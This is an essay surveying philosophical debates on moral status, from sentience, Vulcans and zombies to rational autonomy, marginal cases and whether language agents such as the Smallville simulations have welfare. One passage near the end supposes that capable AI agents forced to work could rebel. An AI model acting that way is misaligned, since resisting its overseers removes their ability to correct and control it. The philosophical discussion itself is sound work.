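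The usual defence is a principle called the resonance constraint. Peter Railton argued in 1986 that nothing is good for a person unless it would appeal to him at least a little if he were rational and knew about it. So by this principle, winning at Go isn't good for a computer that finds nothing attractive. But the constraint doesn't settle whether finding something attractive requires feeling, and much of the recent debate is about that question.

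What counts as a "capacity" to feel is also unclear. Van der Deijl imagines Constanze, whose illness has left her conscious but in a state that is neither good nor bad for her overall. She can't feel pleasure, but a treatment would restore that ability. Doctors who could easily treat her would wrong her by refusing, so moral status can't depend on what someone can feel now. But if every being that could come to have good experiences has moral status, then frozen embryos have it, and so do computers that future engineers might make conscious.

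Van der Deijl's solution is that being conscious gives someone a level of welfare, even if that level is zero. Constanze's level is zero, whereas a penny has no level at all. Similarly, water can be at zero degrees, but the number seven has no temperature. This is a large change to Bentham's test because it makes consciousness the crucial feature, rather than good and bad feelings.

### Three positions

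In *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, Shepherd distinguishes three positions on what a being needs in order to matter morally for its own sake. Valence sentientists think it needs experiences that feel good or bad (psychologists call this quality "valence"). Broad sentientists think it needs consciousness of some kind, but not pleasure or pain. Non-necessitarians think it may not need consciousness at all.

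These positions have the same implications for nearly every being anyone has met, so philosophers compare them using imaginary beings. A Vulcan is conscious but never feels anything pleasant or unpleasant. A zombie behaves like a person but has no experiences.

| Being | Valence sentientism | Broad sentientism | Non-necessitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | Matters | Matters | Matters |
| A Vulcan | Does not matter | Matters | Can matter, perhaps because it has goals |
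| A zombie | Does not matter | Does not matter | Can matter, perhaps because it has goals |
| A river | Does not matter | Does not matter | Does not matter, unless something other than a mind is enough |

### Zombies on the track

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers returns to two claims from his 2022 book *Reality+*. The first is that only conscious beings have moral status, and the second is that they don't need pleasure or suffering to have it. He tests the first claim with a zombie, a being that lacks consciousness but is otherwise as much like a person as possible. It talks, goes to work and cries out when someone treads on its foot, but there is nothing it is like to be one.

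Chalmers imagines a runaway trolley heading for one conscious human, whom we can save only by diverting it towards five zombies. He would save the human, and he says this reaction is common but not universal. If it is right, a zombie's life matters much less than a human's. It might still matter a little, so he also considers a choice between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies, leaving aside any effect the zombies have on others. If zombies have no moral status, we should save the chicken.

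Chalmers is unsure about this case, but says that in practice he would kill the chicken. One reason is that he might be wrong about zombies. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that each zombie matters as much as a chicken. A planet of eight billion zombies then has the same expected importance as eight million chickens, so saving the planet makes sense even for someone who thinks zombies probably don't matter.

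His other reason qualifies the claim itself, because zombies can arguably reason and pursue goals, which might give them some moral status. Many environmental ethicists think trees have some moral status without being conscious, and if a tree can have it, a zombie presumably can too. In the article, Chalmers still favours the view that consciousness is necessary, but no longer treats it as settled. He thinks it would be reasonable to hold that a being without consciousness could have partial, and perhaps even full, moral status.

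This caution is justified. Nearly everyone who accepts the set-up would save one human over one zombie, but this shows only that consciousness counts for something. Also, probably nobody can picture a creature screaming and pleading for its life without picturing it in pain.

### Life without joy or pain

Chalmers is much more confident about Vulcans. Philosophical Vulcans, which he names after the *Star Trek* species, have no emotions at all, unlike Mr Spock, who has some. They see, hear and think consciously. They may want to advance science or help their families because they judge these things important, but they feel no pleasure or distress when they succeed or fail.

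No known human is like this, though some conditions partly resemble it. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who doesn't feel physical pain, also experiences little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of positive experiences. People with anhedonia, a condition associated with major depression, feel much less pleasure than other people.

Chalmers thinks it would be wrong to kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human, and "monstrous" to kill one Vulcan to save an hour's drive. He believes killing a Vulcan is about as bad as killing a human and far worse than killing a chicken, which, if true, means valence sentientism is false.

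He supports this judgement by imagining someone whose joys and sorrows are a millionth as strong as other people's. If she matters as much as anyone else, it is hard to see how reducing her feelings from a millionth to nothing could make such an enormous moral difference. If she matters only a millionth as much, real people with muted emotions matter less than excitable people, which is appalling.

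A valence sentientist can reply that someone with only faint feelings matters as much as anyone else, because things can still go well or badly for her, which is no longer possible once the feelings disappear. The strength of her feelings then affects how much she stands to lose on a particular occasion, but not whether she counts. Chalmers also has to accept a sudden jump. He is inclined to think that conscious thought is enough for full moral status, so even the faintest conscious thought would give a being the same status as a person. His argument is a problem for anyone who thinks that full moral status depends on something that comes in degrees.

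### Does a Vulcan have anything to lose?

Valence sentientists often suspect that people sympathise with Vulcans because they imagine them wrongly. In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies discusses an injured motorcyclist who has no bodily sensations after taking a strong anaesthetic but can still feel pleased that he survived. A Vulcan can't feel even this pleasure, and Smithies thinks it can't feel anger, fear or longing either, because these feelings are pleasant or unpleasant. People who picture a Vulcan as a reserved scientist taking quiet satisfaction in her results are therefore imagining it wrongly.

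The philosopher David DeGrazia imagines similar beings, angels who do what is right simply because it is right. They feel nothing when they succeed or fail, so he concludes that they have nothing at stake. Shepherd finds this fairly convincing, since the angels might be morally no different from a supercomputer that solves difficult problems. But he also finds Chalmers's opposite judgement fairly convincing, which suggests that imagining the case more carefully won't settle the question.

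One way to make progress is to ask whether Vulcans can want anything. On Smithies's theory, to feel a desire for something is to feel pleasure at the thought of having it, or displeasure at the thought of not having it. If all desires depend on such feelings, Vulcans have none. Chalmers replies that neuroscientists distinguish "wanting" from "liking" and find that each can occur without the other. People also do plenty of jobs that give them no pleasure. He thinks some desires come from feelings and others from judging that something is important, and that Vulcans can have the second kind. The research supports him up to a point, but it concerns creatures that can both want and like things. It doesn't show that a creature that had never liked anything could want something in a way that matters morally.

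Warren Quinn described a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, and turning on a radio gives him no pleasure. Smithies agrees with Quinn that the man has no good reason to do it. Chalmers thinks the urge gives the man some reason, if not a good one. He also thinks Vulcans are different from the man, because they believe their goals are worthwhile. Smithies answers that such a belief can't provide a reason by itself and, if justified, only passes on reasons that already existed. Chalmers objects that the same argument would count against mathematical beliefs, which people also justify by appealing to intuitions and other beliefs.

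Even if Chalmers is right about this, he may not have shown that Vulcans matter morally. Suppose a Vulcan has an excellent reason to look for a cure for malaria. The cure would be good for millions of people, but it doesn't follow that finding it would be good for the Vulcan. People often have reasons to do things that don't benefit them. If moral status requires that things can go well or badly for a being, we still need to know how things could go well or badly for a Vulcan.

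Smithies also has an explanation for the feeling that killing Vulcans would be monstrous. It would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest to save an hour's drive, but he doesn't think rainforests have moral status. They matter because of their importance to other beings, and Vulcans might too. Chalmers responds that even if a Vulcan's death affected nobody else, it would still seem to him about as bad as a human death.

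This answers Smithies's explanation but not a related one, that a Vulcan's mind might be valuable as a great painting is, without giving the Vulcan moral status. Many people think it would be wrong to burn a great painting even if nobody would ever see it again. Chalmers says his intuition is that a Vulcan matters in much the same way as a person does, not as a painting does, but a reaction to a trolley case probably can't distinguish the two so finely.

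### Why would consciousness matter by itself?

Smithies thinks broad sentientists face a deeper problem, which is to explain why every conscious being has moral status and why no unconscious being does. In *Reality+*, Chalmers wrote that consciousness has value and that whatever is good or bad for someone is so because of their consciousness. Smithies replies that this conflates two kinds of value.

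On Moore's view, a beautiful planet is better than an ugly one even if both are empty, but it isn't better for anyone. Consciousness might have this impersonal kind of value. Smithies considers an example from Andrew Lee in which a universe contains a single creature whose only experience is pain. In one way it is wonderful that this universe contains consciousness, but it would have been better for the creature never to have been conscious. So consciousness could have final value without being good for the being that has it, and moral status seems to depend on what is good or bad for a being. Smithies concludes that if zombies lack moral status because nothing is good or bad for them, then Vulcans lack it for the same reason.

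In his later article, Chalmers speculates that consciousness need not be good for a being in itself, but that it allows friendship, knowledge and satisfied desires to be good for that being, because only a conscious being can find anything meaningful. On this account, consciousness is more like an enabling condition for their value than the ground of it. This avoids Smithies's objection, but still assumes that things can be meaningful to someone who has no feelings about them.

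Very simple minds are another difficulty. Smithies imagines a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. He says it has no interests and nobody could make its life better or worse. Chalmers is somewhat inclined to give the blob partial moral status, though he isn't sure. If the blob doesn't count, he would say that a being needs conscious feeling, thought or agency to have moral status, and that seeing and hearing alone are not enough. He is attracted to the view that any consciousness gives a being partial moral status and conscious thought gives it full status. But then any animal with conscious thoughts would have the same status as a human, so he accepts that he might have to add further conditions.

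Shepherd doubts that Vulcans count and the blob doesn't because Vulcans have much richer experience. If an experience of brightness is worth nothing, and each thing we add to it (colours, sounds, the feel of a breeze) also seems to be worth nothing, then the whole collection should be worthless. This argument isn't quite decisive, because a song can be worth hearing even if a single note isn't. Shepherd has a more convincing example, a piece of lab-grown brain tissue that has developed something like a visual cortex. Vivid, varied, even beautiful images might pass through it, but it would have no more interests than a plant.

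Luke Roelofs suggests that experiences ground moral status only if they can motivate the being that has them. On this view, Vulcans have moral status because they consciously judge that some things are worth pursuing, whereas the blob doesn't. Chalmers thinks this is much more plausible than valence sentientism but worries that it excludes what he calls pure thinkers, minds that contemplate mathematics without any sensation, feeling or motive. He believes that killing one would be about as wrong as killing a person. One could object that a pure thinker has no desire to go on thinking.

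Shepherd objects to Roelofs from the opposite direction by imagining a zombie version of a Vulcan, with the same plans and values but no consciousness. Roelofs says empathy with ordinary zombies is a mistake because they claim to have feelings they lack. But Shepherd supposes that the zombie Vulcan has no such delusions and asks us to consider only its goals and plans. He can't find a good reason to respect the conscious Vulcan's goals and ignore the zombie's.

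The best answer he can find for broad sentientists is that consciousness puts a being in direct contact with valuable things. But a zombie could apparently know that a sunset is beautiful or that a sacrifice is noble, and it is unclear why direct contact should matter so much more than knowledge. Shelly Kagan is willing to accept that unconscious beings can matter. He imagines a scientist about to dissect a small robot while its mother begs her to stop, and he has no doubt that the dissection would be wrong, even though neither robot feels anything. Uriah Kriegel replies that a person would have to be seriously confused to think that rearranging metal plates could harm them.

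Smithies and Shepherd therefore agree that it is hard to include Vulcans while excluding zombies, but Smithies excludes both, while Shepherd is tempted to include both. Some philosophers give a positive reason for including both. Mogensen (2025), for example, argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing is good or bad for it.

Whether Vulcans count makes little difference to how people should treat animals, since Chalmers thinks that any conscious animal can very probably feel pain. The question could matter much more for artificial minds, because he thinks engineers might build machines that consciously perceive or think before they build any that feel pleasure or pain. If valence sentientism were true, people could treat such a machine as a tool, but on the view Chalmers favours, it might have the same moral status as a person.

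### Is pain as obviously bad as it seems?

Valence sentientists have one clear advantage in these disputes: they hardly need to explain why pain matters. When someone burns her hand, the pain seems obviously bad to her without any appeal to moral theory. Kammerer argues in *Ethics without sentience* that this apparent obviousness gives sentience its special standing in ethics, and that the appearance may be misleading.

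People have often been wrong about value. Most ancient Greeks apparently saw nothing intrinsically wrong with slavery, and Kant thought masturbation was very bad in itself. We seem less likely to be wrong that pain is bad, because each of us can apparently confirm it by attending to our own pain. We then infer that the same feeling is bad for a dog, and that a creature with no feelings matters much less or not at all.

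Kammerer's argument against relying on introspection begins with materialism, the view that minds consist entirely of ordinary physical processes. When people attend to their own experiences, the experiences seem to be something simpler than physical processes, something each person knows directly. If materialism is true, then either consciousness as people conceive of it doesn't exist, a view called illusionism, or consciousness exists but is very different from how it seems. Either way, introspection misleads people about what their experiences are, including pain, so Kammerer sees no reason to trust it about how much pain matters.

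Kammerer compares this with obedience to God. Suppose someone thinks people should obey God because God is perfectly good, and then decides that God is just the whole of nature. She has lost her reason for thinking people should obey, though she hasn't proved that they shouldn't. Similarly, he thinks the belief that pain is bad because of how it feels is no longer specially secure, and that we should hold it as cautiously as other moral beliefs. He doesn't claim to show that pain is harmless.

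Kammerer's other argument is about borderline cases. Suppose that in humans, consciousness consists of the brain making information available to many of its systems at once, as one leading theory claims. A rabbit's brain does something similar but not identical, and a bird's brain does so without a cortex. He thinks that in many such cases there is no fact about whether the process is similar enough to count as consciousness, so even knowing everything about the animal's brain wouldn't settle the question. People would have to decide how to use the word, and moral status surely can't depend on that decision.

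Kammerer suggests that ethics could rely on desires instead. An animal in pain usually wants the pain to stop, sometimes desperately, and the pain is bad because it frustrates this desire. Scientists can define a desire by what it does, without relying on introspection. Desires range from the simplest attraction and aversion, which some researchers attribute even to bacteria, to a person's lifelong devotion to a cause. He therefore expects many degrees of moral importance rather than a sharp line between creatures that matter and those that don't.

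### The best evidence in ethics

Many people would reply that the badness of pain is the best evidence there is in ethics. If someone with her hand on a hot stove isn't entitled to believe that what she feels is bad, it is hard to see which moral belief anyone is entitled to. Materialists can say this too. According to Dung's *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, they already accept that introspection is reliable about some things, such as whether a person is in pain or is seeing a red tomato, and think it misleads people only when it makes consciousness seem non-physical. Dung thinks the judgement about pain is roughly "whatever this is, this is really bad", which doesn't depend on any theory of what pain is.

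Dung offers evidence besides introspection that felt pain is bad. This would explain why surgeons should anaesthetise their patients and why it is wrong to hurt people. Comparing cases also supports the view, since an injury that causes agony seems much worse than one that causes only an unconscious reflex, even if the physical damage is the same.

In *Sentientism still under threat*, Kammerer (2024) replies that Dung defends too modest a claim. Dung argues only that consciousness sometimes contributes to value or moral status. Kammerer is challenging the belief that conscious states matter far more than the most similar unconscious states. People need this stronger belief to draw a moral line between creatures that feel and creatures that don't.

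A person in agony who thinks "this is really bad" can be right without knowing which feature of her state makes it bad. It feels terrible, and she also desperately wants it to end. Surgery under anaesthetic doesn't separate these features, because the patient neither feels pain nor wants it to stop. Dung mentions people with pain asymbolia, who feel pain but apparently don't find it bad, so the bare sensation probably isn't what matters. But this leaves open whether what matters is the unpleasant feeling or the desire for it to end. To separate those, we would need a being that has desires but no feelings, such as a Vulcan or a zombie.

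Kammerer's alternative, which appeals to desires, isn't clearly better supported. People may think that desires matter largely because of how hunger, fear and longing feel, but Kammerer says that ethics should use a concept of desire that leaves out all such feelings. A thermostat or a simple robot might then have something like a desire to keep a room at 20 degrees, and few people think it matters for the thermostat's sake whether the room gets cold. So the evidence about desires without feelings seems weaker than the evidence about pain, even if the evidence about pain is weak.

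Dung argues that consciousness may have few borderline cases, because the word "consciousness" may work like the word "water". People picked out water by its look and taste, and its chemical structure then determined what else counted as water. Similarly, a rough description of consciousness could pick out a natural process that most animals clearly have or clearly lack. Some borderline cases would remain, but preferences, rationality and moral duties have them too. For example, a woman might have a duty to give ten dollars a month to charity but no duty to give a million, even though there is no exact cent at which the duty ends.

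Kammerer answers that conscious processes in humans have several natural properties, including their function and the kind of tissue they occur in. None stands out enough to settle what the word refers to, so he still expects many unclear cases. If he is right, there may be no answer to whether some animals are sentient. That would limit how far people could use sentience to decide which beings matter, but it wouldn't cast doubt on the clear cases, such as a person with a burned hand.

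### Does it matter what an experience is of?

Even if feeling is what makes a being matter, the value of its experiences could depend on more than how good or bad they feel. Van der Deijl describes Peaks, a person whose wonderful and horrendous experiences exactly cancel out. If only the total counts, Peaks is no better or worse off than Constanze, who feels nothing good or bad. Some people would prefer Peaks's life for its best moments, and others would prefer Constanze's calm one. Either preference might be about what the experiences are like, or it might come from giving extra weight to great pleasures or great pains.

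A clearer test would be an experience that has value without feeling good or bad. Shepherd can think of only a few candidates: the sense of selflessness that some people reach in deep meditation, the experience of performing an action perfectly but without the usual satisfaction, and the strange perceptions that hallucinogens cause. Beautiful experiences might be another, but they are hard to judge apart from the delight that normally comes with them. Lee's example of a creature that experiences only a slight brightness suggests that most neutral experiences are worth nothing.

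Alternatively, content might make a difference only when there is some feeling for it to add to. In an earlier book on consciousness and moral status, Shepherd argued that an experience needs some positive or negative feeling to be valuable, but that its complex overall shape also matters. Grief for a friend and a toothache might be equally unpleasant, but it seems crude to conclude that they are equally bad. If so, content works much as an enhancer does for good experiences, adding to their value but unable to create it.

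Robert Nozick's experience machine gives a reason to think that how well off someone is depends on more than the feeling and content of their experiences. The machine could give someone exactly the experience of having loyal friends and a successful career. Chalmers uses the example to argue that two people with the same experiences can be unequally well off, because one of them is deceived.

Bradford's example of Nathan, who watches a last sunset with his dying friend, shows why this matters for the claim that some experiences are irreplaceable. Watching next week's sunset might give him just as much pleasure, but the experience wouldn't have the same content, because his friend wouldn't be there. But someone else could in principle have an experience with exactly the same content as Nathan's, just as two brains could be in the same pain. If the woman beside him had been an actor who looked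 and talked just like his friend, he could have had the same experience and felt just as happy, but he would have missed his last evening with his friend.

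## Is intelligence or agency what makes a being matter?

A squirrel and a person can both feel pain, but most people think it is much worse to kill the person. The capacity to feel can't easily explain this by itself, so many philosophers look to what human minds can do. Some say that the ability to solve problems gives a being moral status. Others follow Immanuel Kant in basing moral status on rational autonomy, the ability to govern one's own life by reasons. More recently, some have suggested that having goals of one's own is enough. On this view, a cat stalking a bird could qualify because it has a goal, even though it presumably has no opinion about whether it ought to hunt.

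### Cleverness and self-government

The best argument for intelligence is that it seems to explain why people matter more than squirrels. Crooked Timber's *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008), a critical account of a conference, reports a version by the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which people who think it is worse to kill a human than a squirrel, but don't believe in souls or a divine spark, apparently have to appeal to a difference in mental capacities.

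Mental capacities include more than problem-solving, however. A navigation app finds routes better than most taxi drivers, but nobody thinks that deleting it wrongs it. The forum post *Marginal Cases on Trial* calls the argument that intelligence should matter to moral standing "quite silly and even ad hoc". That is harsh, but anyone who makes the argument should explain why skill at puzzles counts toward moral standing when skill at running doesn't. The natural answers are that intelligence lets a being direct its own life, or that it gives the being more to enjoy and to lose. On either answer, problem-solving matters only because of what it makes possible.

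Kant's view does offer an explanation. On an influential reading that Christine Korsgaard defended, it starts from what people do when they choose. A woman training for a marathon treats finishing it as worth months of effort, though it would be worth nothing to her if she hadn't decided to run. She therefore treats her own capacity for rational choice as a source of value. Other people have the same capacity, so to be consistent she must treat theirs as a source of value too, and never use them merely as tools.

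Choice may not be the source of this value, since relief from a migraine seems good before anybody chooses it, and relief from pain seems good for a dog, which can't reflect on its choices. A simpler point in Kant's favour is that a person can understand a proposal and refuse it, so others can wrong her by lying to her or forcing her, while nobody can wrong a river in these ways. But this shows only that rational autonomy is enough for moral status, not that it's required. Someone who burns a baby plainly wrongs it, though the baby can't understand or refuse a proposal.

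### The argument from marginal cases

Babies usually learn to reason, but some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will. Philosophers use the unfortunate term "marginal case" for a human who lacks some property that one might think necessary for deserving direct moral consideration, as *Marginal Cases Versus Species Normality* (2019) explains. The argument from marginal cases, applied to Kant's view, is as follows:

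1. If only rational autonomy gives a being full moral status, then humans who lack it do not have full moral status.
2. Babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities have no more rational autonomy than many animals do.
3. Therefore, if only rational autonomy gives full moral status, these humans have no better claim to it than those animals.

The argument works equally well against intelligence. The argument's conclusion conflicts with ordinary convictions and with the rules for medical research. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, scientists may do research on animals if it could contribute significantly to human health and they minimise the harms and risks. They may enrol cognitively disabled people in potentially harmful research only if those people are likely to benefit, the risk is negligible and their legal representatives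 consent. This protection covers people who understand the research no better than other primates would.

Someone who finds these practices inconsistent could conclude that animals deserve better treatment, or that some humans have a lower status than most people think. *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) says that the philosophers who introduced the comparison had animals in mind. They took for granted that cognitively limited people are as inviolable as anyone else, and used this to criticise common beliefs about animals. But the comparison can also support the second conclusion. According to Crooked Timber, Peter Singer and McMahan both treat cognitive capacity as a measure of moral status, which implies that killing someone with severe cognitive impairments is less wrong than killing other people, other things being equal.

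Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give convictions about disabled people in moral theory. The belief that it would be terrible to experiment on a disabled child is much more secure than any theory on which only rational autonomy counts, so it seems reasonable to give up the theory first, though such convictions could in principle be a prejudice in favour of our own species.

### Potential, species and guardians

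A defender of Kant could instead say that babies have full moral status because they have the potential to reason. This doesn't cover people whose disabilities permanently prevent them from reasoning, and it seems to give full status to embryos. It is also unclear why a future ability should give someone a present right. A law student may become a judge, but she can't sentence anybody yet. Michael Tooley imagined injecting a kitten with a chemical that would make it grow up with a mind like an adult human's. The kitten would then have the potential to reason, but few people would think the injection had given it a human being's right to life. One could reply that only natural potential counts, but one would then have to explain why the source of the potential matters.

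Another reply bases moral status on what is normal for a species. Humans are normally rational, so every human has full status, including those who can't reason. *Marginal Cases Versus Species Normality* objects that this depends on a morally arbitrary distinction between species. Suppose, for example, that a dog were born with the mind of a clever adult human and could talk and make plans. If only the normal abilities of its species counted, it would have the status of an ordinary dog, which is absurd. A defender could say that a being has full status if either it or its species is rational. This is consistent, but it doesn't explain how a being gets its status from abilities that only other members of its species have.

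Having a guardian can't be what makes a severely disabled human matter, because a court appoints a guardian to protect someone who already matters. This is a problem for some people's view that she is missing rational agency she should have, which a guardian can supply by deciding for her, whereas a cow isn't missing anything. The same problem arises for what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls full moral status "by courtesy" or "by proxy", if this means that some humans have it only through other people.

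Eva Kittay instead emphasises relationships between people. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies* argues that neither her theory nor McMahan's psychological one adequately justifies the protections they want for infants with severe cognitive disabilities, or for infants whose families and communities don't support them. It concludes that the real justification is a deeply held conviction about who must belong to the community of equals. This conclusion is candid, but it doesn't explain why the conviction is true.

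Speaking of Research's *Objections to the Marginal Case Argument* (2012) rejects moral individualism, the idea that a being's treatment should depend only on its own characteristics. Nobody minds a child kicking a rock, but most people would object if he kicked a dead cat for fun, partly because it would upset others. That is a good reason not to kick dead cats, but it doesn't depend on the cat's moral status. The group also argues that individualism is impractical because people would have to assess the mind of every child, dog and squirrel they met. But rules of thumb would be enough, since nobody needs to test a particular dog before deciding not to kick it.

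### Would a cleverer being count for more?

If moral status rose with intelligence, a physicist would count for more than her less intelligent brother, and a lifeboat crew would have a reason to rescue her first. Beings as far above us in intelligence as we are above squirrels could then justifiably treat us as we treat squirrels. To avoid this, many philosophers say that everyone above a certain threshold counts equally. John Rawls compared this to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside even though some are nearer the centre.

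*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that sentience and sophisticated cognitive capacities both come in degrees, so a theory has to justify both the property it chooses and the degree it requires. A threshold set at the reasoning of an ordinary adult excludes babies, while one low enough to include babies also includes many animals. Wherever the threshold is set, a tiny difference in ability could make an enormous difference in status.

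Kantians can partly answer this by putting the threshold at the ability to understand a proposal and refuse it. Anyone who can do this is entitled to have others respect her refusal, and being good at algebra doesn't make it count for more. This is an attractive account of why adults are equals. But adults often overrule a six-year-old who refuses to see the dentist, because she doesn't understand what will happen to her teeth. Much cleverer beings might likewise say that we don't understand what we are refusing. Kantians would have to insist that an adult's understanding is good enough, however much more someone else understands.

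### Goals without feeling

The agency view requires much less than Kant's. In Shelly Kagan's version, a being has moral standing if it has preferences about itself that guide its behaviour. According to Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Kagan understands these preferences as dispositions to act in ways that tend, given the being's beliefs, to bring certain things about. A hen looking for somewhere to nest and a toddler reaching for a biscuit probably qualify, so the view has less trouble with marginal cases than Kant's. It also implies that someone could wrong an agent by thwarting its aims even if the agent felt nothing.

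One argument that agency could matter without feeling starts from beings that have both. Suppose a writer asks her friend for an honest opinion of her novel. A convincing lie would make her happier, and she would never find out, but most people think her friend should respect her request. If so, her preference matters apart from how she feels about the result. It is then hard to see why the same preference would count for nothing in an agent without feelings. One possible explanation is that a preference matters only if its holder can feel, even when its importance doesn't depend on how fulfilling it feels.

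Some advocates of the agency view ask us to imagine losing all our experiences while keeping our memories, plans and values. The agent who remained would probably continue our projects and try to get its experiences back. A stream of experience without those memories and plans wouldn't seem to be us. These advocates conclude that the agent is what matters, and that experience is something it has and values. But we might want to help this agent only because it is trying to recover something we value too, and that reason wouldn't apply to an agent that wants only paperclips.

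*Response to Taking AI Welfare Seriously* asks how losing a game could harm a chess engine that experiences nothing. An advocate of the agency view would answer that failing to get what it was trying to get is itself the harm. This won't convince people who already think harm requires feeling, so a more detailed example is useful.

### A party in Smallville

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that some existing artificial agents plausibly have welfare, whether or not they are conscious. Its main example is the "language agent", which combines a large language model with files that record the agent's observations, goals and plans. In 2023, Park and colleagues put several of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. The software recorded what each agent observed and used the language model to pick out the agent's important memories, draw general conclusions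 from them and write a plan for the day.

One agent's starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident of the town, asked what activities they would like, and changed its plans in response. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think most theories of desire imply that the agent wanted a party. On some theories, wanting something is being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Others require an inner representation with the right effects on behaviour, and the agent's files contain English sentences about its goals that have such effects.

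If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a successful party was good for the agent. Theories that count knowledge and achievement as good in themselves could also imply that things go well for agents like Voyager, which plays the computer game *Minecraft*, keeps the instructions for every item it learns to make, and uses them to make more complicated ones. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it is likely enough that such systems have welfare to call for extreme caution, though they don't claim to have proved it.

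A language model without these extra parts is a weaker candidate, and they doubt that its desires are stable enough. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared what models said they preferred with how they behaved. The two matched only for certain models, and more closely in some conditions than in others. In another experiment, the models' responses generally changed when the researchers varied the test, though not at random. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* found more consistency. Its separate measures of "functional wellbeing" agreed more closely in larger models, which also tried to end bad experiences when they could. But even perfectly stable preferences would not settle whether satisfying them is good for the model.

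### Does welfare need someone who feels?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on a principle they call Simple Connection: an individual can have welfare if and only if it can have at least one of the goods that welfare consists in. If satisfied desires are one of these goods, and an unconscious agent can have them, then that agent can have welfare.

To support the principle, they imagine giving a zombie a single unchanging experience of white. This doesn't seem to affect whether its achievements are good for it. They think the same is true if the zombie feels constant mild pleasure instead. Consciousness therefore doesn't seem to be an extra condition for all the other goods to count.

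They also point out that someone's life can improve while she is unconscious, if something she wants happens while she sleeps. People who think welfare requires consciousness can say that it requires only the capacity for consciousness, which she keeps when asleep. But then a being with this capacity could have welfare throughout its life without ever having an experience.

Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that Simple Connection needs more support. Health is plausibly good for people, but a plant doesn't have welfare just because it can be healthy. Veit agrees that a constant experience of white would make no difference. He thinks the mild pleasure would make the zombie a subject with welfare, but that satisfying its desires still wouldn't benefit it, because those desires are unconnected to what it feels. If a future machine wanted to help people and felt satisfaction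 when it succeeded, we would think its success was good for it. Veit also accepts that a being could have welfare without ever having an experience. If scientists made an exact copy of a person, froze it and killed it five years later without waking it, he thinks the copy would have had a welfare level of zero.

The plant example is awkward for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, because they agree that growing is in some sense good for a plant but deny that plants have wellbeing. They can say that only goods connected with a mental life count, but then they need to explain why an unfelt desire is more like pleasure than like growth. Veit's position has a weakness too. He says that a desire is relevant to his welfare only if he has consciously experienced it at least once. This explains why an urge he never knew about seems alien to him, but it doesn't establish that a being whose desires are all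 unconscious has no welfare.

### Cooperating with an agent and caring about it

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest another reason to think consciousness is unnecessary for wellbeing. Ethical rules help people with different interests live together, and the concept of wellbeing may exist partly to identify whose interests the rules should cover. They propose that if a new kind of agent has goals that conflict with ours, and political institutions could reduce the conflict, we should treat it as having wellbeing unless there is some reason not to. This would include zombies, which lack consciousness, because we could negotiate with them as well as with people.

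This is a good reason to cooperate with such agents, but not to care about them for their own sake. A banker can keep a bargain with a rival bank because breaking it would be expensive, without thinking that anything matters to that bank. And if the agent became too weak to cause trouble, we would no longer have any reason to bargain with it, whereas moral status is supposed to protect the weak. A baby's inability to negotiate or threaten anybody doesn't reduce its claims on us.

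Advocates of the agency view give other practical reasons for treating artificial agents well. Forcing capable agents to work could lead to rebellion, and preventing it might require oppressive control over people too. If developers can exploit any agent that nobody has proved to be conscious, they will probably exploit some that are conscious. These reasons are serious, but someone could accept them all and still think that only feeling gives a being moral status. The possibility that an agent is conscious, for example, is a reason for caution even if its goals don't matter in themselves.

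### Thermostats, corporations and paperclips

Unique histories are everywhere, and goals may be nearly as common. A thermostat arguably has one, and a corporation pursues profit, gathers information and changes its plans. Another standard example is an intelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If having a goal were enough for moral status, we might wrong a thermostat by keeping it from reaching its set temperature.

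*Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a forum post, makes a similar objection to the idea that a being is happy whenever it satisfies its "reward function", which scores how well it is achieving its goal. If that were true, the paperclip machine would be very happy in a universe full of paperclips, but few people think such a universe would be wonderful. The post also gives the example of an electrical switch with positions labelled "pleasure" and "pain", which obviously doesn't benefit from being moved to "pleasure".

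Agency theorists can escape some of these cases by requiring more than a simple goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention Daniel Dennett's view that a thing has beliefs and desires only if attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. This excludes thermometers, and presumably thermostats. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that earthworms qualify, and they place language agents much closer to adult humans than self-driving cars are. But this is a scale of behavioural complexity, on which a program that plans parties presumably ranks above a newborn baby. It would be a poor guide to how much things matter, though it may be a reasonable guide to which of them have complicated desires.

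Corporations need a different answer, because their behaviour is very complicated. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare them to marionettes. A puppet can behave in complicated ways but has no desires, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. Similarly, if Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and she does so because of her beliefs about what Microsoft is doing. By the same argument, characters in a novel have no desires, since the novelist decides what each of them does.

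This condition may exclude too much. Suppose tiny clerks took over the work of someone's brain cells, each knowing which of her movements he was helping to cause. She would behave as before, but by this condition she would no longer have desires. The condition might also exclude language agents. In Smallville, a language model is given a description of someone who wants a party and predicts what that person would do next, much as a novelist might. If the model has thoughts about the agent's behaviour, the agent looks like a puppet. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could say that the model has no such thoughts, or that it is part of the agent as a brain is part of a person.

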